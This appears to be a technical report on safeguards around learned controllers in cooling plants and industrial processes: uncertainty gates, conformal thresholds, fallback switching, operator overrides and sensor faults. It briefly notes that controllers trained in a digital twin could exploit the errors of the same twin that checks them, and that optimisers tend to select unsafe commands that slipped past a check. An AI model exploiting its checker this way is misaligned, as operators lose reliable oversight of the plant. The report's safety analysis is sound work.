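A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting points. Training makes their forecasts similar where data are plentiful, but the forecasts can differ elsewhere, so their standard deviation serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Five networks that forecast 23.7, 23.9, 24.2, 24.6 and 25.1 °C have a mean of 24.3 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs one network many times with randomly chosen units switched off.

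A Gaussian process is a statistical model that treats the outputs at similar inputs as correlated. Engineers choose a kernel, a function that determines how quickly the correlation k fades with distance. After a single noise-free measurement, the standard deviation at another input is

σ = σ₀√(1 − k²),

where σ₀ is its value before any data. Near the measurement k is close to 1 and σ is close to zero, while far away k is close to zero and σ returns to σ₀. With the common kernel k = e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance in units of a chosen length scale, σ is 10 per cent of σ₀ at d = 0.1 and 80 per cent at d = 1. Exact calculations become expensive with many measurements, so Chan and colleagues summarised about 20,000 records by 500 representative points.

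*Deep Evidential Regression*, a 2019 paper, introduced a network that estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. Its output ν acts as the number of imaginary observations behind the forecast, and the epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by ν. In simulated robot tests by Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, an evidential network took only 1 millisecond per decision, compared with 7 for an ensemble. But the network learns ν in training rather than counting data, and Jürgens and colleagues find that such networks do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Their scores may be useful for ranking inputs, but they are not direct estimates of error in degrees.

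Novelty detectors measure how far current conditions are from the training data, without using the forecast. One detector uses the distance to the nearest few training examples. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the centre of the data while allowing for correlations between variables. A third uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

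Unfamiliar conditions are not always dangerous, though. A server room may be unusually easy to cool on the coldest day in its records. Some detectors also miss novel inputs because they use only features that a network learned for another task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that those features may not distinguish new inputs from old ones, in which case no threshold can separate them.

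### The pessimistic rule

A gate can combine a forecast and its uncertainty in one test. It permits a command only if

μ + ασ ≤ limit,

where μ is the mean forecast, σ is its standard deviation and α is now the number of standard deviations that engineers require as a margin. In the server room, the fallback can take over safely at 25 °C or below, so let the limit be 25 °C and α = 2. A command with a forecast of 24.6 ± 0.1 °C passes because 24.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 24.8. A command with a forecast of 24.3 ± 0.5 °C fails because 24.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 25.3, even though its mean is lower. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the cooling agent of Luo and colleagues applies a rule of this form.

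An ensemble's spread alone may be too small a margin because it leaves out noise. If random changes in computer load add a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the first command's total uncertainty is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32 °C. The test then gives 25.2 °C, so the command fails.

Searching many commands for the best one makes it more likely that an unsafe command passes the check. Suppose 100 possible commands would all take the room just above 25 °C, and the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed. Each command has a 2.3 per cent chance of passing by mistake, so the chance that at least one passes is 90 per cent. These commands use less cooling than the safe ones, so a controller that minimises energy would tend to pick one that passed. Real forecast errors for similar commands are correlated, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge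 that, in their own method, a margin of three standard deviations gives 99.87 per cent confidence about one fixed action, but not about the best of several hundred or about a whole run.

### Turning a score into a threshold

The figure of 2.3 per cent holds only if σ is accurate and the errors are normal. Conformal calibration avoids both assumptions by using past errors. In the standard version, which Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, describe, engineers do the following:

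1. They set aside n past forecasts that they did not use for training.
2. They give each one a score, such as the actual temperature minus the forecast, divided by σ.
3. They sort the scores and take number (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. Here ε is the miss rate they will tolerate.

With 99 past forecasts and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 2.6, α should be 2.6 and not 2.

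The proof assumes that the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being at or below the threshold. This holds even if the network is poor, because large past errors produce a large threshold.

However, the 95 per cent is an average over all conditions. Coverage, the share of outcomes within the predicted bound, could be 99 per cent on nine days out of ten and 59 per cent on the tenth. If the tenth day is always the hottest, the bound is least reliable when the room is closest to its limit.

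A stricter threshold catches more bad forecasts but also causes more false alarms. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a gate that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them causes about three needless handovers daily. Each one leaves the server room without cooling for four minutes. The gate would need a false-alarm rate below 0.05 per cent to average less than one needless handover a week.

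A gate that blocks unreliable inputs can avoid switching rapidly on and off by using separate thresholds for closing and reopening. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot that relies on body sensors alone when its camera images are unreliable. The gate blocks the images when a reliability score falls below 0.5 and readmits them only when the score reaches 0.8. In simulation with severely corrupted images, the robot climbed stairs successfully in 95 per cent of attempts, compared with 73 per cent for a version without the gate.

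### Gates in process plants, power networks and robots

Chan and colleagues show what can happen when a controller does not account for uncertainty. Their controller starts up a simulated polymer reactor, using a Gaussian process model trained on 95 of 100 recorded start-ups. The model predicts the long-run reward of taking each action and then following normal operating practice. Every half hour, the controller chooses the action with the highest predicted mean minus κ standard deviations, less a small penalty for changing its settings. This is the same pessimistic rule, adapted for values where higher is better. It discourages unfamiliar actions but does not switch to a fallback controller.

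With κ = 0, 13 of 15 runs failed. In those runs the controller raised the coolant temperature to its maximum of 400 K, although no recorded start-up had exceeded 344.4 K. For actions this far from its training data, the Gaussian process predicts the average reward in that data, which at that point was higher than its predictions for familiar actions. The reactor overheated to more than 550 K, compared with a target of 350 K. With κ = 3, none of 15 runs failed and the reactor temperature never exceeded 355.7 K.

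A smaller penalty, κ = 0.5, also worked for this model, with no failed runs. A second Gaussian process, with a different kernel, was about as accurate on held-out records but controlled the reactor much less safely. With κ = 0.25, 12 of its 15 runs failed, and with κ between 0.5 and 2, the reactor typically stayed outside the recorded conditions for the whole period after the first 20 hours. The two models were also trained differently, so the kernel may not be the only cause, but accuracy on past records was still a poor guide to which model would control the reactor safely. All the runs started from the same state, and measurement noise was the only disturbance.

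*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) tested a gate that hands over control in a simulated power network with 907 connection points. A learned controller sets generators, batteries and other equipment, and an ensemble of neural networks estimates the long-run result of each action it proposes. If the disagreement between these estimates reaches a threshold, an optimal power flow solver takes over and computes the cheapest settings that satisfy the power network's equations and limits at that moment.

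Zhang chose the threshold from simulated states in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference controller. With the threshold set to miss 10 per cent of these states, the solver took over in 75.8 per cent of held-out episodes and removed 94.0 per cent of the excess cost of broken limits in critical states. With the threshold set to miss 20 per cent, the solver took over in 61.5 per cent of episodes and removed 88.0 per cent of that cost. So most of the benefit came from using the learned controller much less. Handovers might be rarer in ordinary operation, because Zhang's tests included unusual loads, weather and sensor readings.

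The same study compared the ensemble with four novelty detectors. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar episode, all of them scored the unfamiliar one higher about 97 to 99 per cent of the time. But only the ensemble's score was useful for predicting harm. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while the detectors' correlations were between −0.16 and −0.22.

The solver's equations provide a trusted model of this network, so engineers could use them to check each learned command directly, as the run-time checks described earlier do. Zhang also had to calibrate each ensemble separately because the ensembles' scores were on different scales. A plant that retrains its controller daily would need a new threshold every day.

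Shithil and Liu's gate hands over to a recovery controller, trained on human demonstrations, if either the predicted risk or the epistemic uncertainty is too high. Both checks are useful because an action can be familiar but dangerous, or look safe only because the network has no relevant data. Across three tasks, the combined gate led to 23.5 per cent fewer unsafe events than a gate based on risk alone and 31.1 per cent fewer than one based on uncertainty alone.

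In one task, a real robot arm learned to insert a USB connector during three-hour sessions. Unsafe events fell from an average of 32 per session with the gate based on risk alone to 15 with the combined gate, and the final success rate rose from 66 to 83 per cent. However, when the researchers added distracting objects or rearranged cables, the network flagged only 57 per cent of unsafe trajectories. Shithil and Liu say their method does not guarantee zero violations.

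Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, use a gate for a different decision: whether a trained controller should enter service at all. Engineers first specify a "contract", the mix of normal and difficult conditions that the controller must handle. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of them. After simulated stress tests, a network estimates the controller's risk p, and conformal calibration on 500 other controllers supplies a margin q. The rule has three outcomes:

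- Deploy the controller if p + q ≤ 0.05.
- Reject it if p > 0.05.
- Otherwise abstain, and leave the plant to a conventional controller.

If its assumptions hold, the method limits the chance of deploying an unsafe controller to 10 per cent. In simulations of papermaking and a standard chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of the deployed controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent under a gate based on a deep ensemble. The method also reached a definite decision in 88.6 per cent of cases, compared with 79.8 per cent for the ensemble gate. But when the operating conditions differed from the contract by 30 per cent, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 19.4 per cent. Regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2 per cent.

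### Models that are confidently wrong

Disagreement between networks reveals an error only if the networks make different errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that replace slow engineering simulations, notes that an ensemble never explicitly compares a new input with the training data. If the networks in an ensemble have learned similar solutions, they can agree closely on a wrong answer.

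In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) gives an example in which an ensemble of ten networks predicted how far a steel bumper would deform in a crash. A band of two standard deviations around their mean should have contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time, but on average it contained only 42.2 per cent of the true values. Monte Carlo dropout covered 100 per cent in the same tests. Chavare used only five held-out simulations, so the ranking of the two methods may not carry over to other problems, but the ensemble's low coverage is a serious problem for a gate with α = 2.

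Conformal calibration would raise α in response to such errors. This works only while new conditions resemble the calibration data, and a controller's own actions can change the conditions. *Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (2026) studies simulated boats that choose where to measure an oil spill. Typically, 22 per cent of the measurements in the training data were on the spill, but the share rose to about half when a neural network guided one of the planners. The ensemble's errors grew under this shift, while its estimated uncertainty fell as measurements accumulated. Evidential networks performed better under the shift, despite the theoretical objections to them.

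Ensembles can still be the best available choice. In the image-recognition tests in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), they had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared and best separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. But the average gap between their confidence and accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points on normal images to 20.6 on heavily corrupted ones.

Some changes are invisible to all these methods. Suppose dust blocks a filter in the server room and no sensor measures the airflow. The temperatures and commands look familiar, so the networks agree and the novelty detectors raise no alarm, although the same command now cools the room less. Only comparing past forecasts with what happened would reveal the problem, and by then the room has started to warm.

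### Errors that come in runs

Plant data also violate conformal calibration's assumption that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. If the forecast for 11:55 was too low, the forecast for noon probably is too.

This often reduces average coverage only slightly. Barber and Pananjady prove a limit on the loss, and in their example the limit is roughly proportional to how long errors persist divided by the amount of calibration data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also finds only mild losses if the data's statistics stay constant and the influence of the past fades quickly. If errors in the server room persist for two hours (24 forecasts) and engineers calibrate on a week's data (2,016 forecasts), the ratio is about 1 per cent.

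Collecting enough data can take a long time. *Neural Barriers* (2026) adds conformal bounds to a controller based on control barrier functions. Coverage started below its target and reached it after about 1,000 samples. That controller collected them in 10 seconds, but collecting as many in the server room would take three and a half days.

Good average coverage can also hide very bad days. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, study how much coverage varies from one period to the next. For independent errors, its standard deviation is

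√(ε(1 − ε)(1/n + 1/m)),

where n is the number of calibration forecasts and m the number in the new period. With ε = 0.05, a week of calibration and one day of operation, this is 1.4 percentage points. If errors persist so strongly that 24 consecutive forecasts carry only as much information as one independent forecast, it rises to about 6.7 points. A day with 85 per cent coverage would then be unremarkable, and on that day 43 temperatures would exceed their predicted bounds, many of them in a row. One bad forecast matters little if the next decision corrects it, but a long run of them can carry the room past its limit.

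Engineers can partly allow for correlation over time by calibrating on blocks of consecutive data instead of single points. In tests by Jang and colleagues on time-correlated data, this reduced the share of unsafe deployments from 8.2 to 6.1 per cent. Zhai and colleagues also use blocks to test whether low coverage is a real fault or normal variation. When errors persist for very long periods, coverage may not follow a normal distribution, so a standard deviation is not enough to judge it.

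### Gates beside a proved envelope

Switching to the fallback is safe only if the fallback can handle the current state, and an uncertainty estimate doesn't measure that. A gate that first switches when the server room is at 26 °C does so too late. The pessimistic rule above avoids this problem only because its 25 °C limit comes from a calculation about the fallback.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) starts from a fallback that provably reaches its goal. At each step, the wrapper chooses between the learned controller and this fallback in a way that preserves the proof, so the guarantee does not depend on uncertainty estimates. Where such a fallback exists, a gate can still help inside the proved envelope by stopping wasteful actions early. If the gate also compares forecasts with measurements, it may reveal that the plant no longer matches the model used in the proof.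 A mistake by the gate then reduces performance, but the envelope still enforces the limits.

Without a proved envelope, a conformal gate can at best guarantee an average miss rate, and only in conditions like those of its calibration data. Most plants also cannot supply enough data to guarantee a very low rate. For a miss rate of at most ε, the standard method needs at least 1/ε − 1 past forecasts before it can set a finite threshold. For a rate of one in a million, a controller that makes 288 decisions a day would need about nine and a half years of calibration data from a plant that did not change during that time.

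## Operator limits and local checks in AI-run cooling

When engineers at Google and its partners let learned controllers run real cooling plants, they put several modest safeguards around the controller instead of relying on a mathematical proof, and they left operators in charge of the limits. One safeguard is local verification, in which the on-site control system checks each command against its own limits before any equipment carries it out. Each safeguard can be imperfect, because a dangerous command does harm only if it gets past all of them, but this holds only if the same mistake doesn't defeat them all.

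### Google's move from recommendations to direct control

Google (2016) announced that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40 per cent. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the system then only made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out themselves. The operators learned some useful practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found the work too demanding and asked whether they could get similar savings without it.

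By August 2018, Google had a system that controlled the cooling directly, in a five-minute cycle:

1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperatures.
3. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies the safety limits, and sends it to the site.
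4. The control system on site checks the command against its own limits and then carries it out.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- Uncertainty estimation removes actions whose effects the networks cannot predict with confidence.
- Two-layer verification checks the chosen command twice, in the cloud against a list of limits that the operators wrote, and on site against the local system's limits.
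- The cloud software and the equipment on site communicate constantly.
- Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety limits.
- Automatic failover puts the system into a neutral state if the AI violates a limit.
- Smooth transfer prevents sudden changes during a failover.
- Conventional rules on site run the cooling whenever AI control ends.
- Human operators can override the AI at any time.

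The conventional rules act as the fallback controller. Gamble and Gao do not prove that these rules could return the plant to safety from every state the learned controller might reach. Confidence in them comes from the automation industry's long experience with such rules. The failover starts only after a limit is violated, so operators have to set the limits well short of dangerous conditions.

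Google confined the learned controller to a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Savings still grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Within this range, the controller also surprised the operators, for example by using winter weather to produce colder water than normal.

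### What a check on site can catch

A local check works even if the cloud software is wrong. It can stop a command corrupted by a software bug or a transmission error, or one that satisfies an out-of-date limit in the cloud. It cannot help if someone entered the same wrong limit in both places.

A local check against operator limits can also pass a series of commands that are each within the limits but together overheat the plant. Suppose the operators of the invented server room require at least 60 per cent cooling at all times. At u = 0.6, the room warms by 0.08 °C per minute and would go from 24 to 27 °C in under 40 minutes. A minimum of 72 per cent would prevent this, but the learned controller could then never save energy by letting the room warm up.

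The weaker limit becomes more useful when operators combine it with monitoring and a fallback. The Simplex threshold of 22.5 °C for 5-minute checks allowed for the cooling being turned off completely. If the local system enforces u ≥ 0.6, the room can warm by at most 0.4 °C between checks and by 2.0 °C during the changeover, so the threshold rises to

27 − 0.4 − 2.0 = 24.6 °C.

Limiting the learned controller to a narrower range of commands therefore lets it remain in control across a wider range of temperatures. This calculation needs a model of the room, and Gamble and Gao publish no comparable model for Google's plants, where many more machines and temperatures interact.

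Limits on commands were the main protection in another Google experiment of 2018. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, controlled the fans and water valves of dozens of air-handling units on the server floor of a large data centre. Their controller started with almost no knowledge of the plant and spent three hours exploring. Every 30 seconds it changed each fan speed and valve position u by a random amount v:

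u(t + 1) = max(u_min, min(u_max, u(t) + v)), with v between −Δ and Δ.

The range from u_min to u_max came from past operation, and Δ limited sudden changes, which can wear out the hardware. The controller then fitted a linear model to the results and used it to plan within the same limits. The planner penalized missed targets for temperature and air pressure but set no hard limits on them. Lazic and colleagues describe no separate fallback.

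Ranges taken from past operation are more reassuring for one fan than for a whole floor. If each fan has run at its minimum speed at some time, separate limits allow all of them to do so at once, even if that has never happened.

Tight limits also give the learner less information. Lazic and colleagues trained a second model on a week of records from the old controllers, 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration. Because the old controllers had hardly varied their commands, the resulting controller strayed further from its targets and cost about 7 per cent more to run than the one trained on the exploration data. Operators who start with a narrow range and widen it later, as Google planned to, accept slower learning in exchange for lower risk.

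### Writing the limits down

In 2022 Luo and colleagues reported experiments in which DeepMind and Google worked with the building-controls company Trane to adapt the data-centre method to commercial buildings. The experiments used two chiller plants, one cooling several university buildings and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

The learned controller had to obey 59 limits on its commands and 24 limits on measurements. The command limits were absolute, while the building managers tolerated small violations of the measurement limits. Writing down all the limits was hard because the managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had never needed to list every unacceptable one in advance. One limit capped a temperature at a value that depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the managers.

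In some control steps the limits conflicted and no command satisfied all of them, so the learned controller returned control to the conventional rule-based controller. The engineers traced these failures to particular conflicts and resolved those conflicts with Trane. They found other problems by comparing the two controllers' decisions. When the rule-based controller took actions that the learned controller was not allowed to take, they relaxed the limits.

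Limits that are too strict are easy to notice. A limit that is too loose or missing may cause no trouble until the learned controller finds a command that saves energy by going beyond what a proper limit would allow. The command breaks no written rule, so local verification does not stop it.

Sensor drift also complicates these limits. In one example, the supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C) at the main sensor. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main one, so a setpoint of 45 °F gave a main-sensor reading of 43 °F. The learned controller learned to request 47 °F, which still met the limit. A fixed cap of 45 °F on the setpoint would have blocked this harmless saving.

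However, the trick is safe only if the main sensor is right. If that sensor shows 45 °F but reads 2 °F too low, the water is actually at 47 °F. If a technician corrects the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47 °F will produce water above the limit until the learned controller adapts. Luo and colleagues recorded a sudden recalibration of this kind in their data.

### From 100,000 candidates to one command

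The learned controller chose each command by search. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there would have been about 10 million combinations. The command limits reduced these to roughly 100,000, and the software dropped candidates at random if more remained. For each candidate, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 measurements that had limits over the next 15 minutes. The software discarded candidates that might break a measurement limit, applying the pessimistic rule with a margin of one standard deviation. The search had to finish within a minute to act on fresh readings.

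The controller usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5 per cent of steps, or about 14 times a day, it explored instead, favouring promising commands on which the networks disagreed. Exploratory commands had to satisfy the same limits, but by design their predicted effects were the least certain.

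The building's control system made the last check and could alter a command before passing it to the equipment. Luo and colleagues treated this system as part of the plant, so the networks in effect learned what happened after each recommendation, including any local changes to it. This works as long as the local system handles a given recommendation consistently, but several times during the experiments, engineers modified the software that carried out the commands.

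The engineers wrote rules to choose how many chillers to run and left the other settings to the search. To protect the chillers, the managers did not want them to start and stop more than once every two hours. Turning one off therefore required predicting whether the others could provide enough cooling for the next two hours, but the neural networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The engineers also tested each new version of the networks before using it. Early versions had learned to predict from the plant's state alone, without using the commands. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this fault because the commands rarely changed in the records. Such a network would predict the same temperature for every candidate, so its safety test would either pass them all or reject them all. The engineers therefore collected a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra energy used when too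 many chillers run at low load, and checked whether the predictions changed correctly when one setting changed. An overall score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

### Removing the learned controller

The conventional rules controlled both buildings by default. The learned controller could send recommendations, but the building system ignored them until an operator turned a switch. After that, Luo and colleagues describe two automatic reasons for returning to the rules:

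- The learned controller broke a limit by more than the permitted amount.
- It produced no command, because of a software fault or conflicting limits.

Google's team or Trane could also remove the learned controller at any time if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Trane then had to turn the switch again by hand before the controller could resume.

This arrangement resembles Simplex, except that the first rule applies only after a violation. That is reasonable when an office becomes slightly too warm, because the discomfort is temporary and the conventional rules can correct the temperature. If a violation could damage equipment, the operators would need a safety margin like the one in a Simplex threshold.

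### Testing commands against physics

The networks in the buildings learned about heat from operating records. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore started from a physical law instead. In 2022 Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, proposed a safety filter to keep a server hall below 32 °C. When the temperatures have settled, their simplest model gives the temperature of the hot air as

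T = T_in + cP/f,

where T_in is the temperature of the supply air, P is the power the servers use, f is the airflow and c is a constant fitted to past data. Suppose the supply air is at 18 °C and the servers warm it by 12 °C, so that the hot air is at 30 °C. If the learned controller cuts the airflow by 20 per cent, the air warms by 12/0.8 = 15 °C and reaches 33 °C. The filter could lower the supply air by 1 °C, raise the airflow from 80 to about 86 per cent of its original value, or combine smaller changes to both.

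Fitting c requires only records of normal operation, because the same law holds at temperatures the hall has never reached. A neural network trained on the same records predicted unsafe temperatures poorly. Accurate predictions required data from overheated halls, which operators seldom have and do not want to create.

All the tests were simulations. Over 50 days of learning, a controller that was only penalised for overheating broke the limit hundreds of times. With a filter that also modelled how temperatures change over time, it broke the limit five times. In another test, which used server loads recorded in a real data centre, the filter reduced violations from 3,446 to 42, and to 18 when it also allowed for the fastest recorded rise in load. Wang and colleagues also report that their filters did better than Simplex, but their version of Simplex switched only after the hall had become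 unsafe, whereas Sha's design is meant to switch before that happens.

They acknowledge that random changes in server load make it hard to rule out every violation. They suggest adding another layer, in which sensors check the hall every second and a standby unit blows cold air straight into the hot zone when the temperature approaches the limit.

A digital twin simulates the whole cooling system and adjusts the simulation to match incoming sensor data. One reason for building digital twins is that operators don't trust AI control. Uptime Institute (2025), a data-centre research and advisory body, reported a trust rating of only 35 per cent for AI control of data-centre equipment. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this distrust with a system that tests each action before the plant carries it out. Several learned controllers propose actions, and the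 twin simulates them. The software replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one and selects the best action, which an expert can approve, change or reject.

This is close to a run-time check, but Black-Box Simplex also requires a recovery plan for after the next command, and the published procedure for the twin does not. The procedure also depends heavily on one model. The learned controllers trained in the same twin that was later used to check them, so they could have learned to exploit its errors without any of the checks revealing it.

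Zhang and colleagues built their digital twin from a real data centre, and its predictions of the cooling plant's total power were wrong by 1.86 per cent on average. The best learned controller used 4.09 per cent less energy than conventional rules and stayed within every temperature and humidity limit. The researchers measured both results in the twin, not in the running plant. Some of the twin's errors would affect both controllers equally and cancel out in the energy comparison, but an error in a predicted temperature would not cancel out against a fixed limit. The real plant could therefore exceed a limit that the controller met in the twin.

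### A production data centre with no described fallback

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a large commercial data centre in China. They then let it set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units. It ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 without breaking a safety or operating limit, including the 25 °C limit on the cold air supplied to the servers.

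A server on site ran the controller and wrote its commands directly into the cooling units. Zhan and colleagues describe no local check between the server and the units, and no separate fallback that would take over automatically. The training objective lowers the reward when temperatures exceed their limits, which encourages safe behaviour but cannot block an unsafe command.

The data centre's operator provided some protection by limiting how many cooling units the controller could run. At first it could run only four in each room, while the original controllers ran the others. After successful tests, the operator raised the limit to six, and finally to all ten or eleven. In the early stages, the remaining units could have made up for some of the controller's mistakes, but this protection was gone once it controlled the whole room.

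The software also averaged each command with the previous four to avoid abrupt changes, but this can delay cooling when it is needed quickly. If the learned controller commands full cooling after commanding none, the equipment reaches full power only with the fifth command, 20 minutes later. The hypothetical server room would warm by another 3.3 °C before it began to cool.

Zhan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in a test room with 22 servers, comparing their method with other ways of training a controller. Two of the other methods used less energy in some conditions but let the cold air exceed its limit. Their own controller had no violations in its six-hour tests. Staying within the limit therefore seems to have depended heavily on the learned controller itself. Without an independent safety envelope, the operator has to rely on choosing the right training method and on the next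 retraining going equally well.

### Comparing the savings and counting the violations

The energy savings in these reports measure different things:

| Source | Tested in | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | Several Google data centres | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling | The same sites before AI control |
| Luo and colleagues | Two chiller plants | 9% and 13% of plant energy | Conventional rules on alternating days |
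| Lazic and colleagues | One server floor | 6% and 9% of cooling cost | A week under the old controllers |
| Zhan and colleagues | Two server rooms | 14 to 21% of air-cooling energy per unit of server energy | The old controllers at similar server loads |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulation | 22.7 to 26.6% of the data centre's total power | A simulated conventional controller |
| Zhang and colleagues | Digital twin | Up to 4.09% of cooling-system energy | Conventional rules in the same twin |

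In the rooms that Zhan and colleagues controlled, the air-cooling units used only 4 to 6 per cent as much energy as the servers, so cutting the units' use by a fifth saves energy equal to about 1 per cent of the servers' consumption. The much larger figure from Wang and colleagues includes the servers' fans, which slow down when the supply air is cooler. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) points out that double-digit savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve.

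Luo and colleagues ran the most careful comparison in real plants. They alternated daily between the learned controller and the conventional rules for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The engineers had already tuned the conventional rules, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be greater. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the learned controller saved least in hot weather with high loads, when a plant has the least spare cooling capacity.

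By contrast, Lazic and colleagues compared one day of running their controller with a week of running the old ones. They compared costs only when conditions were close to their targets, which covered about 74 per cent of the data for each controller. This makes the cost comparison fairer, but it leaves out the times when the plant was furthest from its targets, which matter most for safety.

The safety records are even harder to compare. Luo and colleagues show results for one of their two sites, where the learned controller met the measurement limits most of the time and violated them about as often as the conventional rules did. Some limits were so tight that neither controller could meet them. An operator who was satisfied with the conventional rules may find this acceptable, but the results show only relative safety over a few months. Gamble and Gao say that Google's system operated safely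 but give no count of violations.

Zhan and colleagues reported no violations in 2,000 hours, the strongest of the results from real plants, but that is less than three months. If violations occurred at random at a constant average rate, a plant that averaged one every four weeks would have about a 5 per cent chance of running for 2,000 hours without any. Rare events, such as a failed pump during a heatwave, may not have occurred in that time.

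The people who built these systems also wrote the reports on them. A company that supported Zhan and colleagues' experiments contributed both funding and co-authors. This does not make the measurements wrong, but an outside investigator would probably have asked how often the safeguards intervened. Gamble and Gao do not report how many commands Google's local systems rejected or how many failovers occurred. Luo and colleagues mention that the building system sometimes removed their controller, but not how often. Without such figures, readers cannot tell whether a record without incidents means that the learned controller seldom proposed anything dangerous or that the local system stopped it every day.

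## What the envelope must assume about its sensors

The safety records of AI-run cooling plants are based on sensor readings. If a thermometer in Zhan and colleagues' server rooms had read too low, the supply air could have exceeded its 25 °C limit without anyone counting a violation. A safety envelope has the same weakness because it acts on the plant's measured state, which may differ from its actual state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, note that work on barrier filters often assumes perfect measurements.

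Suppose the thermometer in the invented server room reads 1 °C low, and the learned controller always asks for as little cooling as possible. The barrier filter lets the reading rise to the 27 °C limit and holds it there, while the room settles at 28 °C. A larger α reduced the violation when the filter's model was wrong, but it makes no difference here, because the filter applies the limit to the reading instead of the true temperature. A controller that kept the room at 24 °C would be safe with the same thermometer, but one that saves energy by running at the limit exceeds it by the full 1 °C.

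### What each approach needs to measure

| Approach | What it needs | What a wrong reading does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold for the fallback | Every state variable at every check | The fallback takes over too late |
| Run-time check or predictive filter | An accurate starting point for each forecast | The computer approves a plan that is safe only from a different state |
| Barrier filter | The current state, with little delay | The filter keeps the reading within the limit, but not the plant |
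| Shield | The current discrete state, or a list of all the states it could be | The shield permits actions that are safe only in a different state |
| Uncertainty gate | Readings as accurate as those in its training and calibration data | The networks agree on a forecast of the wrong reading |
| On-site limits on measurements | A sensor that the learned controller does not share | Both checks miss the same violation |
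| On-site limits on commands | No measurement of the plant | Nothing |

Most envelopes need every state variable, including some that no sensor measures directly. The decision module needs a car's speed as well as its distance from a wall to determine whether the car can stop in time. Suppose the car has only a distance sensor, accurate to 0.1 metres, and the module computes speed from two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart. The computed speed can be wrong by 2 metres per second. For a car braking at one g from 30 metres per second, this changes the stopping distance by about 6 metres. Averaging more readings reduces the error but makes the estimate lag further behind the car's current speed.

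Old readings can be as harmful as inaccurate ones. Without cooling, the server room warms by 0.5 °C per minute, so a reading that is two minutes old can be 1 °C too low. If the thermometer gets stuck at 22 °C, the error keeps growing. The filter with α = 0.1 requires no cooling at 22 °C, so the room could pass 27 °C after ten minutes and keep warming. A time stamp reveals a late reading, but not a stuck sensor that keeps sending the same value on time.

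A bad reading can also disable a shield, because the shield permits every action once the readings show plant behaviour that its model excludes. If the gauge on the water tank jumps from 50 to 60 litres in one second, the shield cannot distinguish this fault from a real surge that violates its model.

Uncertainty gates can miss a steady sensor fault because their networks forecast the next reading from the current one. If both readings are 1 °C low, the forecast still looks accurate, and conformal calibration on such data sets a threshold for errors in predicting the reading, not the actual temperature.

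Limits on commands do not depend on sensor readings. If the on-site system never lets the cooling fall below 72 per cent, the room cannot warm up, whatever the thermometer shows. On-site limits on measurements work best with their own sensor. A second sensor can reveal a fault, as when two water sensors in one of Luo and colleagues' buildings differed by 2 °F, but the difference alone does not show which sensor is wrong.

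### Paying for a known error with a margin

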